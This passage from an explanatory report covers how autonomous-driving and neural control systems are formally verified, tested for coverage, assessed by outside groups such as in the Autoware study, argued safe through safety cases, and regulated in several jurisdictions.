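| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 192 | 5 s | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Spacecraft obeying a speed limit as it docks | 512 | 40 s | No tool proved it |

A third tool could prove the quadrotor's climb only for a starting range 100 times narrower in each of six variables. The spacecraft looked stable in simulations, but one tool's over-approximation grew too large to be useful. Frequent decisions also make proofs harder, because each one can add approximation error. A cart that balances a pole makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, and the only tool to prove that it works had to shrink the starting range to 40% of its width in each variable.

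Driving software is far larger. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), direct proofs about planners with millions of neurons are intractable. The paper instead has the large network propose a path and a small controller follow it, so the proof only has to cover the controller.

### Why cameras are difficult

The braking example describes the sensor with a simple formula, in which the reading is within 1 m of the true distance. No such formula describes which images a camera can produce when an obstacle is 20 m away. Even a small color image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and most combinations of those numbers don't resemble anything seen on a road. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that few studies deal with camera images directly.

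Researchers instead train a second neural network to generate the image for each state, then analyze the two networks together. Earlier generators varied the image with random noise that had no physical meaning. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained a generator whose inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions.

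The method was tested on a simulated car that has to stop for a stationary obstacle. A grid divides distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as unsafe if simulation finds a collision from any state in it.

| Images and method | Proved safe | Unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Gray, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
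| Color, new method and image generator | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Nearly all the unresolved color cells are ones the program had not yet reached. Finishing them might bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

The controller's decisions affect the outcome in only about 30% of this test's space. In about 32% of the space, no controller could stop the car in time, because full braking slows it at 7.93 m/s². In about 39%, the car stops safely whatever the controller does, because the model slows it at 2.53 m/s² even without braking. *Closing the Loop* uses this fact to verify in microseconds that cells are safe, without analyzing the network.

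Better perception can also make a proof harder. The color results are for a simple perception network that misjudged distance by 0.38 m on average. A larger network reduced the error to 0.17 m, but the program proved only 10 cells safe with it in about ten GPU-hours, compared with 120 for the simple network.

### The proof is about a model

A proof about the braking car assumes that the brakes deliver 4 m/s² and that the sensor error never exceeds 1 m. If the error were 3 m, the car could hit the obstacle. The gap between the model and reality is wider in the camera study, because Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their image generator on simulated pictures, and no guarantee connects the generator to a real camera.

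Simulation also depends on a model, so this objection doesn't favor testing in a simulator over proof. A proof at least requires engineers to write down their assumptions, some of which they can then check on the road. But a simulator can include rain, reflections and a crowd of pedestrians, while current proof tools need a much simpler model.

### Worst cases and likelihood

Reachability analysis treats every disturbance in the set as equally important, however unlikely it is. One of the competition's test systems is a collision-avoidance controller that advises a pilot, who can respond with several different accelerations. When the aircraft is initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, one tool proved that it avoids a near miss if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but a near miss happens if the pilot always chooses the least helpful one. The analysis does not estimate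 how often pilots behave that way. Engineers can prove almost nothing about a moving car if they assume other road users might do anything physically possible.

Engineers can answer this by choosing a set that contains nearly all disturbances and then estimating how often reality falls outside it. If the system is safe for every x in X, then:

P_fail ≤ P(x is not in X)

Suppose the braking car's sensor errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. A single reading then places the obstacle more than 1 m too far away with a probability of 2.87 in 10 million. The car takes at most seven readings before it stops, so its collision probability is at most about 2 in a million, even if the errors are correlated. Showing this by plain sampling would take about 1.5 million runs without a failure. The calculation still depends on the far tail of the error distribution, which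 is hard to measure.

### What counts as correct driving

O'Kelly and colleagues, who measured crash probabilities on a simulated highway, object to the idea of proving a driving system correct. They imagine a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether this is correct depends on how much it endangers other people and on whether the specification forbids it. The car would fail if the specification simply banned running red lights. Adding an exception for escaping a truck would require further exceptions for pedestrians on the crossing, cross traffic and so on. Excluding unavoidable crashes from the specification also requires rules about blame, which may contradict one another.

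This is a good argument against trying to prove that a car always drives correctly. It is weaker against trying to prove narrower claims, such as "the car stops before any stationary obstacle that it detects at least 30 m ahead". That guarantee would be useful even if the case of the truck remained unsettled.

Measuring crash probability avoids only some of the difficulty. O'Kelly and colleagues use the shortest time to collision as their score, but someone still has to choose the threshold for danger, and the score doesn't account for the red light.

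### A proved monitor for an unproved controller

Engineers can also leave the complex controller unproved and instead prove properties of a simple program, called a runtime monitor, that checks on it. Several times a second, the monitor tests whether a fallback controller could still keep the car safe if it waited until the next check to take over. If not, the fallback takes over immediately.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the fallback is to brake hard. Let r be the measured distance, e the largest error in it, v the car's speed, δ the time between checks, a the strongest acceleration the main controller can command, and b the fallback's braking rate. The main controller may continue as long as:

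r − e > vδ + aδ²/2 + (v + aδ)²/(2b)

The first two terms on the right are the farthest the car can travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 10 m/s, with e = 1 m, δ = 0.1 s, a = 3 m/s² and b = 5 m/s², the fallback takes over when the reading falls to about 12.6 m.

The proof works one check at a time. If the condition holds now, the car will still have room to stop at the next check, even if the main controller accelerates as hard as it can. If the condition fails at that next check, the fallback uses that room to stop the car. The proof doesn't depend on the main controller's network, which can have billions of neurons and change every week.

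But the monitor must detect the obstacle and estimate correctly how well the car can brake. If it relies on the same camera network as the main controller, both can miss the same person. On ice, where the car brakes at 1.5 m/s², the fallback would have to take over at about 37 m. The formula also gives no protection against a pedestrian who steps out just in front of the car.

The fallback must bring the system to a safe state. Stopping is usually reasonable on a quiet street, but the cars that stopped during San Francisco's blackout obstructed ambulances and fire engines, and an airliner can't stop in flight.

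TCAS plays a similar role on airliners, as a safeguard that works independently of air traffic control. According to Katz and colleagues, it can miss gliders and ultralights, which may not carry the transponders it relies on, and it gives many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace, which can erode pilots' trust. Similarly, wider safety margins in a car's monitor cover larger sensing errors but make the fallback system brake unnecessarily more often.

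Even a safeguard that works as designed protects only against the situations its designers accounted for. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. According to Katz and colleagues, the collision avoidance system TCAS had performed as intended.

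## Deciding when testing is enough

Developers have to stop testing eventually, although they can try only finitely many of the infinitely many possible situations. Song and colleagues asked practitioners at a car company for their open questions about testing, and half of the 12 questions concerned completeness. One of the two highest-rated questions was how to argue that testing is complete when a single network learns the whole driving task. A search for research on that question returned 159 papers, and only one qualified.

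### Four measures of coverage

Coverage measures how much of the space of possible situations the tests have reached. Corso and colleagues describe the first three measures in the table, and carmakers often use the fourth.

| Measure | Testing can stop when | What the tester has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | Its upper limit is below a threshold | A disturbance model, p(x) |
| Disturbance coverage | The tests fill the space of disturbances evenly | A range for each disturbance |
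| State coverage | The runs have visited most of the states the system can reach | The variables that describe a state |
| Scenario coverage | The tests include every listed kind of situation in the operational domain | The list |

Only the failure probability measures risk directly, but it doesn't show which situations the tests covered. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure. Even in that many runs, there is a 74% chance that a particular situation with a probability of 1 in 10 million per run never occurs.

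Testers also have to decide in advance when they will stop. Suppose a car's failure rate is exactly the limit p, so the standard test should pass it only 5% of the time. If the testers extend the series from 3/p runs to 4.7/p after one failure, and to 6.3/p after a second, the car has three chances to pass and does so 9.4% of the time.

Disturbance coverage needs no probabilities. One version, dispersion, is the radius of the largest ball that fits into the space of disturbances without containing a test:

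dispersion = the maximum over all x of the distance from x to the nearest test

Dispersion is hard to compute for many disturbances, so testers can use an average over a grid of n points with spacing δ. With dⱼ for the distance from grid point j to the nearest test:

coverage = 1 − (1/n) × the sum of min(dⱼ, δ)/δ over all grid points

Coverage depends on the grid spacing. Suppose a single disturbance ranges from 0 to 1, and testers try 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. These five tests cover 100% of the points on a grid with a spacing of 0.25, but only five of the nine points, or 56%, on a grid with half that spacing.

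Star discrepancy measures how evenly the tests are spread. It is the largest difference between any region's share of the tests and its share of the volume, where the regions are usually boxes with one corner at the origin. If the pedestrian's walking speed is in the lower half of its range in 70% of the tests, the discrepancy is at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

Dispersion reveals a single gap better than star discrepancy does. If 1,000 tests form an even grid on a square, removing those in a circle that covers 1% of the area more than doubles the dispersion but changes the star discrepancy by only about 0.01. Both measures treat likely and unlikely disturbances alike, and a failure that occurs only under very exact conditions can fall between tests. Both also become impractical for long runs, because there are too many possible sequences of disturbances for any set of tests to cover.

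For long runs, testers can instead measure how many different states the system has visited. But many states are impossible to reach, and nobody knows exactly which. If only 4% of the state space is reachable, a tester who waits for 90% coverage will never stop. One remedy, described by Corso and colleagues, is to stop when further runs hardly increase coverage. However, coverage also stops growing when a search gets stuck revisiting the same states.

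State coverage can miss a failure when testers leave out a relevant variable. If testers had described the Mars Polar Lander by its height, speed and leg positions, a safe simulated descent would have covered the state at 40 m. The fatal descent matched that state on all three variables, but the software had stored a false touchdown signal.

Scenario coverage is easier to explain to a regulator, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Eight road layouts, 5 kinds of weather, 3 levels of light, 6 kinds of road user and 10 maneuvers make 7,200 combinations. Testers can cover every pair of values with little more than 80 tests, but those tests would miss most combinations of three, such as ice, a low sun and a pedestrian. Speed and timing also vary continuously within each combination.

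Only one paper qualified in Song and colleagues' search, and it addresses these variations. Its method collects real examples of a maneuver, such as a lane change, learns how their speeds and distances vary together, and generates plausible new versions. The practitioners found this highly relevant but still didn't know what coverage to aim for or how much was achievable.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

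A list of scenarios cannot show how much it leaves out, but the pattern of rare entries in a log can. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a way to estimate this during their codebreaking work in the Second World War. Suppose a fleet logs N encounters with other road users, and N₁ kinds of encounter appear exactly once. Then:

chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁/N

If 30 kinds of encounter appeared exactly once in 10,000 encounters, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is about 0.3%. This estimate comes from treating a randomly chosen encounter from the log as if it had come last. Its kind would have been new only if it appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of 30 of the 10,000 encounters.

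The standard error is about √(N₁ + 2N₂)/N, where N₂ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly twice. If N₂ is 20, the 95% interval runs from about 0.14% to 0.46%. The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- The encounters are independent and come from the same conditions as future ones. A log from a summer in Phoenix gives no information about snow, and a hundred pictures of one cyclist are a single encounter.
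- The testers define the kinds sensibly before they count. If all pedestrians are one kind, few kinds appear only once. If every color of coat makes a new kind, almost every encounter is unique and the estimate approaches 100%.
- The log identifies each kind correctly. If the software mistakes a person in a costume for a shrub, the log shows a familiar shrub.

The estimate can reveal whether risk is spread over many rare hazards. In the discussion of heavy tails, one invented car had a single hazard that caused a failure every 100,000 miles, and the other had a thousand hazards, each a thousand times rarer. Over a million miles without repairs, each car has about ten failures. The first car's failures are all of one kind, so N₁ is zero. Nearly all of the second car's failures are of different kinds, so the estimate is about one new kind every 100,000 miles, which is almost exactly right.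 Repairs would distort the count, because a repaired hazard cannot appear twice.

An unseen kind of encounter may be harmless, so 0.3% is not a crash rate. But a fleet that has a million encounters a day would at first meet about 3,000 a day of kinds the developers had never seen. Reducing the estimate to one in a million would take 3 million encounters, even if only three kinds appeared exactly once among them.

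### An outside assessment in two stages

Most developers choose their own tests and stopping rules. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that an outside organization can carry out without seeing a car's software. An earlier version appeared in 2025 under the same title, without the part number. In October 2026, *Part II*, by the same group, reported results for Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source driving software Autoware.

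The first stage resembles a driving test. It covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. For that skill, the researchers used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to grade possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake compared with human drivers. They left out trivial and impossible cases and tested the riskiest of the rest most densely. The car drives each case three times. It fails the case if it collides in any run, and it fails the skill if it fails any case.

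Autoware passed six skills. It handled cut-ins, following another car, vehicles drifting over from a neighboring lane, people at crosswalks, partly blocked lanes and traffic lights without a collision. It failed the other eight:

| Skill | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a person who crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% |
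| Responding to a vehicle that turns left | 99 | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle that enters a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Responding to a vehicle that turns right | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |

A pass is weaker evidence than it may seem. The cut-in test had 36 cases, or 108 runs. If these had been drawn at random, 108 clean runs would rule out only crash rates above about 2.7%. Liu and colleagues aim for 95% confidence in a different way. They assume that a car that passes one case will also pass similar cases, so one pass can count for many untested cases. They narrow the range of cases a pass covers as the risk increases.

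Their own second stage gives a reason to doubt this assumption. It places the car in simulated traffic for whole laps of a route with junctions and roundabouts, and uses importance sampling to make other drivers behave dangerously more often. In one small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a path around an entering vehicle and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so a pass in a nearby case would not have ruled it out. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

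Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million miles. In many crashes, Autoware had the right of way and didn't slow down for an aggressive driver until that driver was in its path. It also stopped at a green light for a car facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic lights.

Liu and colleagues argue that their simulated traffic is realistic because its human drivers have a crash rate of 2.93 per million miles, close to the real rate. But they had adjusted how often these drivers make mistakes until the crashes matched real statistics, so the agreement is not an independent check. They also gave Autoware the true positions of other road users, so the test did not cover perception errors.

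The procedure clearly exposed a weak system, but it is harder to say how well it would measure a good one. This was an easy case for importance sampling because the system crashed three times per 1,000 miles, often enough for plain sampling to produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 simulated miles. A Tesla passed all ten cases it drove on a test track, but ten is too few to support a conclusion about its safety. The second stage also has no pass mark and only estimates a crash rate.

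### How a safety case joins the evidence

Developers can combine such results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer claims that its car hits someone in at most 10 of every million crossings at crosswalks in dry daylight. The developer could divide the claim into three parts:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Collisions per million crossings, at most |
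|---|---|---|
| The car rarely hits anyone in familiar kinds of crossing | Importance sampling in a simulator, with selected runs repeated on a track | 4 |
| In unfamiliar kinds, at most 0.3% of crossings, it stops in time in all but 1 in 1,000 | A Good-Turing estimate from the fleet's logs, and tests with kinds of crossing withheld from the developers | 3 |
| It rarely drives in rain or darkness by mistake | The fleet's logs compared with weather records | 2 |

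The argument is that these parts include every way the car could hit someone while using this feature, so the total is at most 9 per million. A reviewer can challenge each step. For example, the second row needs about 3,000 tests without a failure and a reason to believe the withheld crossings resemble those nobody has thought of. Without evidence that the car stops in unfamiliar situations, those situations could cause 3,000 collisions per million crossings, 300 times the whole allowance.

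The developer also has to combine the uncertainties. If each of the three limits holds with 95% confidence, all three hold together with at least 85% confidence. To claim 95% confidence in the total without assuming that the errors are independent, the developer needs about 98.3% confidence in each limit.

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American standards organization UL, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. It lists hazards and topics for developers to consider, and calls for independent assessment and for measurements that show whether the safety case's claims remain true in use. It does not prescribe a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

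ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to distinguish a person in a dark coat from a dark wall. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers redesign the system to address known hazards and test further to look for unknown ones, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The results can become evidence in a UL 4600 safety case.

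Liu and colleagues consider both standards inadequate because they focus on the vehicle's own functions rather than how it behaves in traffic. But a developer could use their crash-rate estimate as evidence in a safety case, so the approaches are compatible.

### What regulators require

Regulators are adopting safety cases more readily than fixed pass marks. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials to show that a system is at least as safe as a competent human driver. They must also show that their test methods are credible, let auditors examine how they manage safety, and report on the system's performance after release.

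The safety case must contain claims, arguments and supporting evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules set no single performance threshold. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they define a competent and careful driver, without presuming that any one approach is better. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement with different benchmarks.

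The UN approved two texts under different treaties. One is a global technical regulation, which countries can write into their own laws. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, provides for countries to recognize one another's approvals. Countries have six months from July 30, 2026 to object to Regulation No. 185, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026). It takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object, although UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month.

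The requirements elsewhere differ mainly in how much a developer has to show before release:

- In the European Union, a vehicle needs type approval before sale. The regulation for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, combines performance requirements and tests with documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system.
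- In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales had also considered other standards, such as being safer than the average human driver, and the need for any standard to be measurable. The Act leaves the detailed evidence to a statement of safety principles and further regulations.
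- China is preparing mandatory standards for cars that sometimes need a person to take over and for cars that need none within their operational domain, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In June 2026 the draft was complete and awaiting approval, as 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, reports. It includes standardized test scenarios.
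- In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal equipment standards. No federal rule requires approval of how a car drives before it goes on sale.

*ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, from the US regulator NHTSA, proposed a voluntary program to evaluate driverless cars. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the agency has since withdrawn the program and is adapting equipment standards to cars without manual controls. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that bills for a federal framework were still before Congress in mid-2026. States can set their own conditions, which is how California could bar Waymo from its freeways.

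The National Academies recommend shifting from investigating safety after accidents to having manufacturers demonstrate it before broad use. They note that aviation regulators usually get involved early in development, while the US road safety regulator more often gets involved near the end.

### Confirmation bias

A developer who tries to show that a system is safe may look mainly for supporting evidence. Leveson, who developed STPA, has made this objection to safety cases and prefers to ask how a system could be dangerous. An example of the problem is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had not dealt properly with the fire hazard.

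Defenders of safety cases reply that a written argument at least gives independent reviewers something specific to attack. Reviewers can ask what evidence would make each claim false, repeat a sample of the tests, and choose scenarios the developers have not seen. This works less well if the developer chooses and pays the reviewers, or if the reviewers only read the documents they receive. For example, the specialists who reviewed the Mars Polar Lander's descent were satisfied with the contractor's description of the software.

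For each claim, developers can also choose a measurement that could refute it once the system is in service. In the crosswalk example, they could count how often the cars meet unfamiliar kinds of crossing. If 60 of the next 10,000 crossings were unfamiliar, the claimed limit of 0.3% would no longer be credible, even if nobody had been hurt. The developers would then have to revise the argument or restrict where the cars drive.

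Such indicators work best for problems that show up often before they cause serious harm. After Waymo changed its software in June 2026, its vehicles still entered closed freeway lanes, which showed that the change had not solved the problem. But the indicators would not detect a fault that gives no warning before a fatal crash. Developers also have to set the limits before release, since a company that chooses them after seeing the data can explain away almost any result.
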